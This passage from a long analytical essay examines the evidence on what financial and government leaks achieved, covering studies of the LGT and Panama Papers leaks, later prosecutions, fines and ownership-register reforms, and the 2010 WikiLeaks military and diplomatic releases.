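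The two figures match exactly, but the profit margin and discount rate are only illustrative. A margin of 0.3% would give 18 billion. Also, the 10% comes from bank deposits, which make up only about a quarter of the financial wealth in havens.

The comparison group is a bigger worry. The banks with no ties to evasion were smaller and mostly served Swiss customers, while the investigated banks included international giants such as UBS. Large international banks were writing off losses on American mortgages at the time, so some of the investigated banks' extra fall may have had nothing to do with LGT. Johannesen and Stolper read two weeks of front pages in a leading Swiss newspaper and found no other story that could have pushed down Swiss banks in general. This check does not fully rule out the effect of bad news about one or two very large banks.

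The same newspaper supplied twelve later events up to October 2016, including the HSBC leak and the Panama Papers. After these, deposits in havens fell behind by only about 2.5 points. The banks' abnormal loss peaked at 0.7% on the third day and shrank to 0.4% by the fifth. People searched online for terms such as "tax evasion" about as much around the later leaks as around the first, so a lack of attention does not explain the difference.

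Johannesen and Stolper think evaders and bankers learned from the first leak that leaks could happen, and learned little from later ones. Deterrence could therefore persist even if the tenth leak causes only a small reaction, because people who already expect leaks may have stayed out of the business or accounted for the risk. These results only partly fit Fenster's view that leaks have no dependable effects, since the effects varied a lot in size but were usually in the same direction.

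### Colombian taxpayers named in the leak

*Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2021) uses tax records from Colombia, which taxes personal wealth. These records show what people did, whereas share prices reflect what investors expect. From 2015 to 2017, the government let people declare hidden wealth if they paid a penalty, which rose from 10% to 13%. The Panama Papers came out between the first and second rounds of this program.

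In *Wealth Taxation in Developing Countries*, Londoño-Vélez (2021) compared 504 taxpayers named in the leak with 58,979 who were not. All had filed wealth tax returns before and after it. The probability of disclosing hidden wealth rose 27.4 percentage points more among those named than among the others, whose baseline was about 3%. The named taxpayers' wealth tax payments rose about 30% relative to the comparison group, or 134% including penalties.

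The 27.4-point effect is very large, but publicity alone may not have produced it. The government contacted people named in the leak and asked for documents about their offshore activities. ICIJ's *How the Panama Papers spooked Colombia’s elite* recounts that Panama also agreed that spring to share tax information with Colombia, after resisting for years. The agreement threatened anyone with money in Panama, and people named in the leak were especially likely to have some. The estimate therefore combines the effects of being named, hearing from the tax authority and probably having more to hide in Panama.

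Only 4% of the roughly 12,000 Colombians who disclosed hidden wealth under the scheme were named in the Panama Papers. More came forward in 2017, after a new law made evasion punishable by up to nine years in prison. Of the 1,208 people named in the leak whom the researchers could find in the tax records, 755 never disclosed anything, though some of them may have had nothing to disclose.

Disclosure had lasting effects. People who came forward in 2015, before the leak, later reported about 49% more wealth and paid 39% more income tax than similar people who never disclosed. But they chose to come forward, and people frightened into it by a leak might behave differently.

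### Who hides the money

Leaked records can also help researchers measure hidden wealth. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) matched customers of HSBC's Swiss bank, people in the Panama Papers and users of tax amnesties to official wealth records in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. About half of the hidden wealth in the HSBC and amnesty data belonged to the richest 0.01% of households.

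Assuming that all Scandinavian wealth in havens had the same distribution, the researchers estimated that the richest 0.01% evaded about 25% of the taxes they owed. Random audits had found evasion of less than 5% at every level of wealth. Ordinary enforcement had therefore missed most of the evasion by the richest, and the leaks gave tax authorities a much better idea of where to look.

The 25% figure depends on that assumption. HSBC's customers may have been richer than those of other offshore banks, and amnesty users came forward by choice. For this estimate, the study also has no comparison group of people unexposed to a leak, so it measures who was hiding money and not how a leak changed their behaviour.

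### Displacement and automatic exchange

Evasion at one bank may fall only because the money moved elsewhere. Most recent evidence on such displacement concerns a different policy, the automatic exchange of bank data between states. According to the Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026), over 100 countries and territories have begun requiring banks to report foreigners' accounts since 2017. Their tax authorities then pass the data to the account holders' home countries.

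Exchange of this kind is routine and confidential, whereas a leak is a single event that may put names in the newspapers. States created the system in 2014, before the Panama Papers, so that leak can't have caused it. The earlier LGT and HSBC leaks may have helped build political support for it, but none of these studies tests whether they did.

The policy seems to work fairly well. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) reports that it may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax lost to hidden foreign wealth. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) found that newly wealthy Norwegians became much less likely to move money to offshore banks, and that the transfers that did occur were less likely to reduce Norwegian tax payments. It found no increase in complicated ownership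 structures.

Property provides the clearest evidence of displacement. Automatic exchange covers financial assets but not real estate. In *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025) used records of British property bought by foreign companies and found that offshore investors responded to the policy by moving from financial assets into real estate. In an earlier version (2022), they used the Panama Papers and other leaks to identify where some of the buyers lived, and found that the increase in property investment came from owners in countries that had joined the exchange. In this case, the leaks helped researchers detect displacement that automatic exchange had caused.

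Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found in *The End of Londongrad?* that property investment from havens fell when Britain required foreign companies that own property to register their beneficial owners (the real people who own or control them). They saw no strong evidence that buyers switched to suspicious British companies, though some still hid their names. The British and Norwegian results suggest that displacement is common where a rule leaves an obvious gap, but not inevitable.

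Owners can still use legal entities to hide from the exchange system. CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* (2025) describes research from DIW Berlin, a German economic institute, on how hard it is to identify who really owns assets held through companies. In *Behavioural Responses to Wealth Taxation*, Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2025) found that Colombia's richest taxpayers responded to higher wealth taxes by hiding assets in hard-to-track entities in havens. But they were reacting to a tax increase, so the finding doesn't show how they would react to a leak.

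There is very little evidence on displacement caused by leaks themselves. The best evidence against displacement comes from the Scandinavian tax amnesties, whose users did not increase their legal tax avoidance afterwards, according to a 2018 version of *Tax Evasion and Inequality*. However, they had volunteered and may have wanted to put their affairs in order.

Sacco, Arenas and De Domenico (2022), in *The political economy of big data leaks*, are more pessimistic. They used the leaked files to map links between countries and found a tightly connected core that includes the British Virgin Islands, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. They argue that if something disrupted the British Virgin Islands, a smaller haven would take its place. This is plausible, but a map of existing links can't show how those links would change after a disruption. Mossack Fonseca set up more than half of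 its shell companies in the British Virgin Islands, so its central place in the map may partly reflect one law firm's habits.

Leaks and automatic exchange may also affect banks differently. Johannesen and Stolper found that the LGT leak lowered Swiss banks' share prices, but Stolper's *A Step Change in Tax Transparency?* (2017) found that automatic exchange did not affect them. This doesn't necessarily mean the policy was weaker. States negotiated it in public, so investors had time to adjust, and by then Swiss banks may already have lost many of the customers who cared most about secrecy.

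### Effects that the comparisons miss

Together, these studies provide good evidence that exposure changes the behaviour of people and companies named in a leak, and that the first leak in a secretive industry can also frighten others. They provide much less evidence about whether the offshore system became weaker, because comparing exposed and unexposed groups cancels out anything that affects both equally, as a change in the whole system would.

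In the Colombian data, a rise of 27.4 points among 504 named taxpayers means roughly 140 more people disclosed. If the leak also made each of the 58,979 unnamed taxpayers two points more likely to disclose, that would add almost 1,200 people, more than eight times as many, but the comparison would miss them. It would also understate the effect on named taxpayers by two points, because it subtracts the change among unnamed ones. The leak might instead have taught unnamed evaders to hide their money better, and the comparison would miss that too.

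The studies also don't track whether Mossack Fonseca's clients moved to other law firms, which held at least 90% of the market. Johannesen and Stolper mention a model in which offshore banks drop their smaller customers when the risk of detection rises. If banks do this, leaks could shrink the industry while the very richest keep their access to secrecy.

The losses these studies found also do not necessarily reduce anyone's power. A company that loses 0.9% of its value can usually lobby a government as well as before. A Colombian who disclosed a hidden fortune in 2016 paid an 11.5% penalty and could keep the rest openly.

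## The Panama Papers: ten years of resignations, prosecutions and laws

Share prices and tax returns can show that the Panama Papers cost companies money and led some people to declare hidden wealth. The evidence on whether prosecutors won their cases and whether new laws lasted is in court rulings, settlements and statutes, and by late 2026 there were ten years of these to examine.

The anonymous source, who used the name John Doe, dealt with two reporters at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared the files with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and more than 100 media partners. According to the Reuters Institute, outlets in 76 countries published their first stories simultaneously on 3 April 2016, and the partners had run 4,700 stories by the end of the year. Governments could put pressure on editors at home, but none could stop the story everywhere. The partners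 also had plenty to report because Mossack Fonseca had registered 214,000 shell companies (Cota, 2026, *Panama removed from EU's tax haven 'blacklist'*).

### Resignations and removals

The quickest sanction came in Iceland. The files showed that the prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, and his wife owned a company in the British Virgin Islands that stood to gain from the bailout of Iceland's failed banks. Protests broke out, and he resigned two days after the first stories, though no court had ruled against him.

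In 2017 Pakistan's Supreme Court removed Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif from office over his family's foreign properties, and in 2018 he was sentenced to ten years in prison and fined $10.6 million for corruption. A 2023 Supreme Court decision overturned the ruling against him, according to *Panama Papers*, a review of the decade by the anti-corruption group Transparency International. In 2018, Pakistan had looked like the leak's greatest legal success.

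These cases are famous partly because they are rare. By March 2019, the Reuters Institute had found officials who resigned or lost office over the leak in only about seven (8%) of the countries it tracked.

### Acquittals in Panama and a conviction in Germany

Prosecutors raided Mossack Fonseca's headquarters in April 2016, and the firm closed in 2018. Its founders, Jürgen Mossack and Ramón Fonseca, stood trial in Panama for money laundering, partly over services to Brazilian clients under investigation in the Lava Jato (Car Wash) corruption scandal. La Estrella de Panamá's *La Fiscalía apela la sentencia que absolvió a todos los acusados* (2024) reported that a court acquitted all 28 defendants on 28 June 2024 and that prosecutors appealed.

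On 10 August 2026, Panama's Superior Court for the Liquidation of Criminal Cases upheld the acquittals in a 118-page ruling (Newsroom Panama, *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases*, 2026). The judges reasoned in part that forensic experts could not guarantee that investigators had followed the rules for preserving the computer files from the raid, and that prosecutors had not proved that the founders knew their firm was receiving the proceeds of Brazilian corruption.

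The judges also held that trading in companies was not a crime, although they accepted that Mossack Fonseca had a whole team doing it. Witnesses had testified that the firm signed blank documents and skipped checks on clients, but the judges did not think this was enough to prove money laundering.

More careful handling of the computers would not have changed that part of the ruling. If selling anonymous companies is legal, a leak can expose the trade in great detail and still give prosecutors little to charge. Only a new law can stop it, and a new law usually can't be used to punish past conduct.

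The acquittals also gave the exposed firms a grievance. Escala (2026) reports in *Pérez* that after the ruling, the lawyer Alejandro Pérez attacked the ten years of criminal proceedings against Mossack Fonseca and other Panamanian law firms and said that somebody has to pay.

In April 2026 a court in Cologne, Germany, convicted Christoph Zollinger, a Swiss-Panamanian lawyer and former partner in Mossack Fonseca, of aiding and abetting tax evasion. It gave him one year and nine months on probation. He had left the firm years before the leak, but the files linked him to some of its most controversial decisions. ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted* reports that the case concerned 50 offshore companies and about €13 million in lost tax. Zollinger admitted the charge and waived his right to appeal, and prosecutors dropped a charge of forming criminal organisations.

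The German court said the work had been done "in a factory-like manner", which is close to what the Panamanian judges had accepted about the trade in companies. But the German case was about helping people evade German tax, while the Panamanian one was about laundering money from a crime in Brazil. The 50 companies were only about one in 4,300 of those the firm had registered. Frederik Obermaier, one of the two reporters who received the leak, told ICIJ that people who do similar work at other firms should see the trial as a warning. Some may, but a sentence without prison, a decade later, is a fairly mild warning.

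### Banks that withheld information

Regulators have had more success against banks. In July 2026 Sweden's Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator. The leaked files proved that customers of Swedbank's Estonian subsidiary had used Mossack Fonseca, so the regulator asked the bank about its connections to the firm (Cota, 2026, *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*).

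The fine was for the bank's answers to those questions. *New York DFS's $50 Million Swedbank Settlement* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Haynes Boone, explains that Swedbank's first response left out its exposure outside the New York branch. For its second response, the bank gave the impression that it would search its Baltic subsidiaries, then deliberately excluded them. Employees acknowledged that the information belonged in the response. The settlement did not resolve whether the bank had broken anti-money-laundering rules.

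Swedbank's *Settlement with DFS* (2026) gives the same grounds, that the bank failed to disclose information in 2016 and again in 2018, and says all investigations into the bank's past shortcomings are over. Willkie's *DOJ ends its AML investigation of Swedbank without enforcement* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department closed its inquiry in January 2026, a few months after the Securities and Exchange Commission closed its own.

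Swedbank first reacted to exposure by hiding more from its regulator, and this worked for a while. The regulator did not open its formal investigation until 2019, the year the Swedish broadcaster SVT revealed that the bank might have withheld information from American authorities. It took this second round of journalism, three years after the first, for the leak to lead to a penalty.

Another Nordic bank, Nordea, paid the same regulator $35 million in 2024 for weak checks on customers and partner banks between 2008 and 2019. According to ICIJ's *Nordea to pay $35 million to end Panama Papers-linked money laundering probe*, the settlement document cited the Panama Papers. The Reuters Institute also counts New York's earlier $180 million fine against Taiwan's Mega ICBC among the consequences of the leak.

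### How much money governments recovered

Estimates of the money recovered vary, mostly because they cover different things. OpenCorporates' *3 years after the Panama Papers* (2019) put the total at $1.2 billion as of April 2019. In 2025, ICIJ put it at just over $1.3 billion, after it and its partners had sent dozens of information requests to governments. ICIJ's figure covers taxes and fines that authorities have collected as a direct result of the Panama Papers. Sweden, France and Spain account for nearly half of it.

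The total has grown little since 2019, even though Sweden's figure alone rose from $19.3 million in 2021 to more than $237 million by mid-2024. ICIJ says that some authorities corrected their earlier figures downwards, and these corrections must have been large to offset gains of that size. The true sum is probably higher than $1.3 billion, because the United States never shared any figures, several countries don't record which leak led to a payment, and ICIJ used the lower end when authorities gave a range.

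Some totals are higher, including a journalists' count of $1.86 billion from 2025 and looser claims of around $2 billion, but these may include money from other leaks. ICIJ reports that France and Belgium collected about $431 million in connection with Swiss Leaks, its investigation based on files from HSBC's Swiss bank. Several countries collected $76 million after the Paradise Papers (2017) and the Pandora Papers (2021), both leaks from offshore service providers, and Mexico collected $30 million after the Bahamas Leaks. Adding these amounts to the $1.3 billion gives about $1.84 billion, which is close to the journalists' count, though the match could be a coincidence.

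Confusion between money assessed and money collected can produce much bigger errors.

| Country | Collected | Assessed or expected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sweden | $237 million | – |
| France | $208 million | – |
| Spain | $175 million | – |
| India | $17 million | $1.4 billion in undisclosed investments |
| Canada | – | $92 million |
| Ecuador | – | $172 million, including the Paradise Papers |
| Chile | – | $1.5 billion, from several leaks |

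India's $1.4 billion, which made the front page of the Indian Express in 2026, is the value of hidden investments that officials have identified for taxation. The tax is only part of that. Chile's $1.5 billion probably comes mostly from one claim against the mining company Glencore, which is challenging it in court. ICIJ leaves expected sums like Ecuador's out of its total. Canada's tax agency told ICIJ that many taxpayers delay or refuse requests for documents, and they can go to court after an audit, so much of the expected money may take years to arrive.

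$1.3 billion over nine years is about $145 million a year across all the countries involved. That is a lot compared with what the reporting cost, but too little to threaten the offshore industry.

### Ownership registers advance and retreat

The most ambitious reform after the leak was the public register of beneficial owners. If anyone could look up who really owns a company, journalists would need fewer leaks.

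The European Union had started on beneficial ownership registers before the Panama Papers, so the leak deserves some credit for opening them to the public but not for their creation. According to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), a directive of May 2015 told member states to set up registers, but ordinary people could use them only if they showed a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. In 2018, two years after the leak, the EU removed that condition and opened the registers to everyone.

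Public registers soon proved useful. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's register to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. Luxembourg set up its own public register in 2019. The following year, for the first time in the country's history, more companies deregistered than registered. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how much secrecy there had been. Some of that secrecy may also have moved elsewhere, since owners who close a company in Luxembourg can still open one in another country.

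In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access to registers of company owners. The case came from Luxembourg, where a plaintiff argued that the register could expose wealthy people to kidnapping. The judges found that public access let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, and so infringed the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data. They also said that journalists and civil society groups have a legitimate interest in the information because of their work against money laundering.

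At least eight countries suspended access immediately, including for journalists and campaigners. Fourteen formally kept their registers open, but users often had to identify themselves, pay fees or download records one at a time. Many of these obstacles predated the ruling. Transparency International EU calls the fear of kidnapping overstated, because the registers don't list anyone's net worth or a company's assets, and owners may usually give a business address. The group has campaigned for public registers for years, so it isn't neutral, but its point about what the registers contain is a good one.

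The ruling only partly returned Europe to where it was in 2015. Authorities and banks can still use the registers, and journalists can now cite a judgment that recognises their interest in access. But owners can also cite a judgment in their favour, and a parliament can no longer restore access for everyone simply by voting for it, as it could in 2018.

The United States has retreated further. For decades it had been a favourite place to set up anonymous companies, until the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury Department. Transparency International reports that legal challenges and diluted rules under the current Trump administration have weakened the act. Medina (2026) reports in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* that the act is still law but no longer applies to most of the companies that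 reformers had hoped to unmask. A lawsuit has also put on hold a rule on reporting who is behind certain cash purchases of homes.

In 2023 New York's legislature considered its own bill to create a public, searchable database of the people behind limited liability companies, which own many of the state's apartment buildings. Tenant groups, unions and district attorneys supported it. When the law took effect in January 2026, it had no public database and did not cover most of the companies its supporters had in mind. Tenants with no heating may still not know whom to sue, and Lina Rénique-Poole, who helps tenants in about 30 Brooklyn buildings, told Medina that the law hadn't made much difference.

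Campaigners had pushed for that bill after the Pandora Papers, which showed world leaders and very rich people using secrecy havens from the British Virgin Islands to South Dakota. Five years later, ICIJ checked the reforms governments had promised and found that a handful had become law, while many more had stalled, shrunk or disappeared.

Investigations of individuals continue. In June 2026, Cyprus's anti-corruption authority referred former president Nicos Anastasiades to prosecutors for possible abuse of power (Starkman, 2026, *Cyprus anti-corruption watchdog refers former president to prosecutors*). A referral is not a charge, and the fact that ICIJ files this story under the Pandora Papers does not by itself mean the leak caused the inquiry.

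### Rules that lasted

Other reforms have lasted longer, including in Panama. Law firms there must now identify and verify the real owners they work for, and tax authorities must share information about foreign citizens. The country adopted the OECD's reporting standards in 2018 and made tax evasion a crime in early 2019. In October 2026 EU finance ministers took Panama off their list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. Luis Moreno, an economist who campaigns for tax justice, told Cota that they did so because the country had acted on recommendations from the OECD and others after the leak.

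Within about two months, a Panamanian court cleared the people at the centre of the scandal and the EU rewarded the country for changing its rules. The two decisions are compatible because the judges were considering what the firm had done under the old rules, while the ministers were considering the new ones.

It is harder to say how much of this the leak caused. Panama criminalised tax evasion only after international bodies had repeatedly blacklisted it, and it might have done so without the leak. The leak probably made the pressure harder to resist, because it tied the country's name to the scandal. Tove Maria Ryding, a tax policy analyst, told ICIJ that experts had known about the problem, but that after the leak, "things that were impossible before suddenly became politically possible". Her account resembles the argument that exposure matters because it turns an open secret into common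 knowledge, but she had long wanted these reforms, which may have influenced her recollection.

One of the clearest numerical results comes from New Zealand, where foreigners had been using trusts to hide assets. After new disclosure requirements took effect in 2016, the number of foreign trusts fell by 75%, from nearly 12,000 to just under 3,000 in 2020. The steep fall suggests that many users had mainly wanted secrecy. Some may have declared their assets and others may have moved them to a country with weaker rules, but the figures do not distinguish between the two.

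A 2017 law in the British Virgin Islands requires service providers to report companies' real owners to the authorities. Britain created an offence the same year for lawyers who fail to report clients' tax evasion, and members of parliament repeatedly cited the Panama Papers in the debates, according to ICIJ.

Some evidence suggests that the system as a whole has improved. An analysis by the charity Oxfam, cited by ICIJ, found that offshore wealth has grown since 2016 but that the untaxed share has fallen substantially. Researchers attribute the fall to governments sharing information with each other under agreements made before the leak. The richest 0.1% still hold about 80% of the untaxed offshore wealth.

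Transparency International is more pessimistic and argues that anonymous ownership has moved rather than disappeared. It points to Caribbean havens, the United Arab Emirates and property markets where buyers still face few questions. Both assessments could be right. A rich person can pay tax on an offshore company and still use it to hide a conflict of interest from voters, because tax authorities exchange data confidentially.

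### Where reform was likeliest

These cases are all well known, so the Reuters Institute's count, by Graves and Shabbir, gives a better idea of what usually happened. They drew mainly on 130 entries that ICIJ posted on its blog between April 2016 and March 2019, and looked for later news where they could. Their main measure is what share of the 88 countries had at least one outcome of a given type, so a country with ten fines counts the same as a country with one.

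| Outcome by March 2019 | Share of countries |
|---|---:|
| Any official deliberation, public protest or data-sharing | 45% |
| An investigation by a public agency | 34% |
| Consequences for a person or firm | 33% |
| A change in law or policy | 18% |
| Backlash against journalists | 17% |
| An official out of office | 8% |
| No effect, or only backlash | 39% |

Reform was most likely in fairly wealthy European and North American democracies, where new rules almost always came together with inquiries and penalties. Canada, for example, held a parliamentary inquiry and commissioned an expert panel before it tightened its amnesty for tax evaders in 2018. Reform also happened elsewhere. Mongolia, for instance, banned public officials and their families from owning offshore companies. In China, Russia and Turkey, the only response counted was backlash.

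Graves and Shabbir think strong legislatures and policymaking institutions explain much of the pattern. The leak's subject also helped, because international tax already has strong common rules, so one decision by the EU or the OECD can force changes in dozens of countries. Groups such as Transparency International were also ready to use the leak. This fits Roberts's view that leaks change little unless a movement already wants the change. A leak about a matter with no international rules and no organised campaigners would probably have led to less change.

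The 18% represents sixteen "countries or international bodies", including the EU, which is not among the 88 countries. A bigger problem is that the count stopped in March 2019, after three years. By then, the EU had opened its ownership registers and Pakistan had jailed a former prime minister, but courts have since undone both results. The count also misses later effects, such as Zollinger's conviction and the Swedbank fine, and nobody has repeated it.

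### Reprisals against journalists and the source

The fifteen countries where Graves and Shabbir found backlash had a median rank of 92 in the World Press Freedom Index, about halfway down. In Hong Kong, the newspaper Ming Pao dismissed a top editor, supposedly to cut costs, on the day it ran a front-page report on prominent people in the files. A Venezuelan newspaper close to the government fired a reporter for working with ICIJ. Chinese censors reportedly ordered outlets to delete articles, and a minister in the Democratic Republic of the Congo publicly warned journalists to be "very careful" about naming people.

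The two worst cases on the list, however, took place in the EU. A car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in October 2017. In February 2018, a gunman killed the Slovak reporter Ján Kuciak and his fiancée. The Reuters Institute says only that these murders may have been connected to the Panama Papers. Kuciak had worked on the leak, but in his last months he was investigating possible links between Slovakia's prime minister and the Mafia.

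In Malta, journalists faced reprisals and there was very little reform. The Shift News' *Malta's lack of action on Panama Papers leading to backlash against journalists* (2019) reports that the country scored poorly on official action and changes in the law, but high on backlash. The strongest measure against a Maltese institution came from outside the country, when European regulators shut down Pilatus Bank. Even in Finland, which has a very free press, tax authorities threatened to raid reporters' homes for the documents.

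John Doe has stayed anonymous for ten years and, according to ICIJ, still fears for his life. In 2026 Obermaier and Obermayer, the reporters who received the files, said they understood he was "safe for now".

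## WikiLeaks: the military and diplomatic files of 2010 and the emails of 2016

The Panama Papers gave many governments a reason to act, because there was unpaid tax to collect. The files that Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks in 2010 mostly concerned the US government, whose own institutions were best placed to punish the conduct the files exposed. Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to SIPRNet, a network that the US Defense and State departments used for documents classified up to "secret".

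### What the files revealed

In April 2010, WikiLeaks released a video that it titled *Collateral Murder*. The footage, filmed through the gunsight of an American helicopter in Baghdad in 2007, showed an attack that killed a dozen people, including a Reuters photographer and his driver. The deaths were already known, but the video showed how they happened and how casually the crew talked about them. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an internal military investigation had found the crews' actions lawful. Two days after the release, the command responsible for the war said it had no plans to reopen the case, according to The Baron's *No new probe into killing of Reuters news staff* (2010). Many viewers instead accused WikiLeaks of manipulating the footage.

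In July 2010 WikiLeaks released most of a set of about 90,000 military reports from Afghanistan, which described clashes and the killing of civilians. In October it released almost 400,000 reports from Iraq, according to Common Dreams' *Iraq War Logs* (2010).

Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) measured how much the Iraq reports added to public knowledge. The group, which records civilian deaths mainly from press reports, compared a sample of the logs with its own database. It estimated that the logs contained about 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody had reported publicly. Journalists had covered nearly all the large bombings but missed many small incidents. In logs with one or two civilian deaths, about 27% of the deaths had not been public, compared with under 5% in logs with ten or more.

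The logs were also incomplete. They include almost no civilian deaths from the two American assaults on Fallujah in 2004, although other sources document at least 1,226. A leak can reveal only what the institution wrote down, and soldiers had recorded nearly 800 of the dead in Fallujah as enemies.

*Punishing the publisher* (Dougherty, 2020) reports that the logs supplied nearly half of the group's recorded incidents in which troops fired at people or cars they took for a threat, often at checkpoints. Dougherty also gives good evidence that the public would not have learned this without the leak. American ground troops were still active in Iraq in 2010 and 2011, and the equivalent logs for those years were still secret when he wrote.

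The logs also described torture by Iraqi forces. American troops had orders to ignore evidence of it, and they kept handing prisoners to units they knew used torture. The Week's *The Iraq war logs WikiLeaks dump* connects this to Frago 242, a secret Pentagon order from 2004.

At the end of November, WikiLeaks and its newspaper partners began publishing the diplomatic cables. The cables showed, for example, that the State Department had asked diplomats to collect personal data on United Nations officials and that Saudi Arabia's king had privately urged Washington to attack Iran.

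Nobody seems to have gone to prison or lost a job for conduct that the military files exposed. Straßburger (2024) complains in *Where are the Teeth of the Fourth Power?* that the people who uncovered the crimes in the Iraq logs went to jail while those who committed them did not. In October 2024 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was still calling on the United States to investigate the alleged war crimes.

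A few American diplomats lost their posts because the cables made their candid assessments public. Carlos Pascual resigned as ambassador to Mexico after its president objected to his criticism of the Mexican army, and Ecuador expelled Heather Hodges over a cable alleging corruption in its police.

The likely reason for this record is that the military decided whether to investigate soldiers, and it had already cleared the helicopter crews. Lack of attention can't explain the record, since newspapers around the world covered the files for months.

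### The cables and Tunisia's uprising

People who credit the cables with large effects often point to Tunisia. American diplomats had described the family of President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali as greedy and corrupt, and the Tunisian website Nawaat published their cables at the end of November 2010. On 17 December a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread, and Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011.

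Hintz, in *Zwischen Transparenz, Informationskontrolle und politischer Kampagne*, concludes that the revelations about Tunisia and Egypt were one of several important factors in the Arab Spring but did not trigger it. He cites another scholar for this and does not estimate how much the revelations mattered.

The uprising had other strong causes. Many young Tunisians had no work, and the police treated them badly. Mining towns around Gafsa had protested for months in 2008, well before Manning copied the cables. Most Tunisians also knew that the ruling family was corrupt. They may still have learned from the cables that Washington privately agreed, which could have made Ben Ali look less secure and protest less hopeless.

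The timing alone is weak evidence that the cables caused the revolt, because WikiLeaks published unflattering cables about many autocrats who stayed in power. The cables may have helped the revolt, but it had other causes, and they were very unlikely to have produced it by themselves.

### A letter about killings in Iraq

Some also claim that WikiLeaks helped end the American military presence in Iraq. A 2008 agreement required US troops to leave by the end of 2011. The two governments were discussing whether some could stay, and Washington insisted that any who did have immunity from Iraqi courts.

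In the summer of 2011, WikiLeaks released a letter that Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, had sent to American officials in March 2006. According to the information he had received, US troops had handcuffed everyone in a house in the town of Ishaqi and shot them, and an air raid had then destroyed the building. The US military had cleared its commander in June 2006 and called the allegation false.

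CBS News' *Leaked letter* reported that the release put new strain on the talks. An Iraqi lawmaker, Aliya Nusayif, said it would affect any new agreement, and an adviser to Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki promised to revive Iraq's own inquiry. About a month later Iraq's leaders refused immunity, and President Obama then announced a full withdrawal.

However, Iraqi politicians gave other reasons for the refusal. In *With immunity ruled out, U.S. troops unlikely to stay in Iraq*, Gutman (2011) quotes one politician who spoke generally of unpunished killings and another who named the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the killing of 24 Iraqis at Haditha. HuffPost's *It Was the 2007 Nisour Square Blackwater Killings, Not Wikileaks* blames a shooting in Baghdad by American security contractors.

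Immunity also lacked enough support in parliament. Jeffrey (2014), a former US ambassador to Iraq, writes in *Behind the U.S. Withdrawal from Iraq* that only the Kurdish parties, with about 60 of 325 seats, supported it. A majority of the full parliament was 163. Even with the 80 or so members led by former prime minister Ayad Allawi, supporters would have had only about 140 votes, so they also needed Maliki's bloc of about 120. Polls found that fewer than 20% of Iraqis wanted American troops.

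Washington was not fully committed to keeping troops in Iraq either. White House aides feared that doing so would look like a betrayal of Obama's campaign promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. decision to pull out of Iraq follows failed talks* (2011).

The letter probably made immunity slightly harder for Maliki to support, but he already had good reasons to refuse. As the Press Herald noted, it was also unclassified and contained an investigator's questions, so it was not a confession. Abu Ghraib probably mattered much more. That scandal also became public through a leak, when CBS broadcast soldiers' photographs of the abuse in 2004.

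The victims' relatives got very little from the release. ARIJ's *Iraq Should Investigate Arbitrary Execution of Nationals by US Forces* (2012), an investigation supported by a network of Arab reporters, found that the Americans would not reopen the case. Maliki's adviser told the reporter that Iraq could not investigate without American cooperation.

### How much harm the releases did

Prosecutors said the military files exposed the names of people who had given information to American forces, according to Khaosod English's *Wikileaks' Assange Pleads Guilty In Deal With US That Secures His Freedom* (2024). The British defence institute RUSI warned in *The Wikileaks Cables* that a well-organised terrorist group could use the cables to learn how embassies detect potential attackers.

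Other official statements were milder. Benkler (2011) notes in *A Free Irresponsible Press* that Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate the Pentagon's review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised. Gates also expected the cables to have "fairly modest" effects on foreign policy, according to The College Voice (2010). At Manning's sentencing in 2013, Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led the review, testified that he knew of nobody who had died because the files named them.

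The files did harm that a count of deaths would miss. Some informants may have stopped talking, and some people suffered in other ways. In September 2011, after WikiLeaks put the cables online with names included, the Ethiopian journalist Argaw Ashine fled his country because officials had questioned him about a source mentioned in one of the cables.

The size of the leak is easier to estimate than the harm. Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, used the cables' serial numbers to work out how many had not leaked. Allied statisticians had estimated German tank production in the same way during the Second World War. If k documents leak and the highest serial number among them is m, a standard estimate of the total, N, is:

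N = m + m/k − 1

If an embassy's leaked cables for one year are numbered 12, 85, 140 and 203, the estimated total for that year is 203 + 203/4 − 1, or about 253 cables, so the leak exposed 1.6% of them. Across all embassies and years, Gill and Spirling estimated that about 5% of cables had leaked, though the share varied considerably.

This 5% measures only the leak's size, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of sensitivity. One cable that names an informant can do more harm than a thousand about trade fairs. But SIPRNet carried nothing classified above "secret", so the leak could not have included the most sensitive messages.

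### Locked networks and monitored staff

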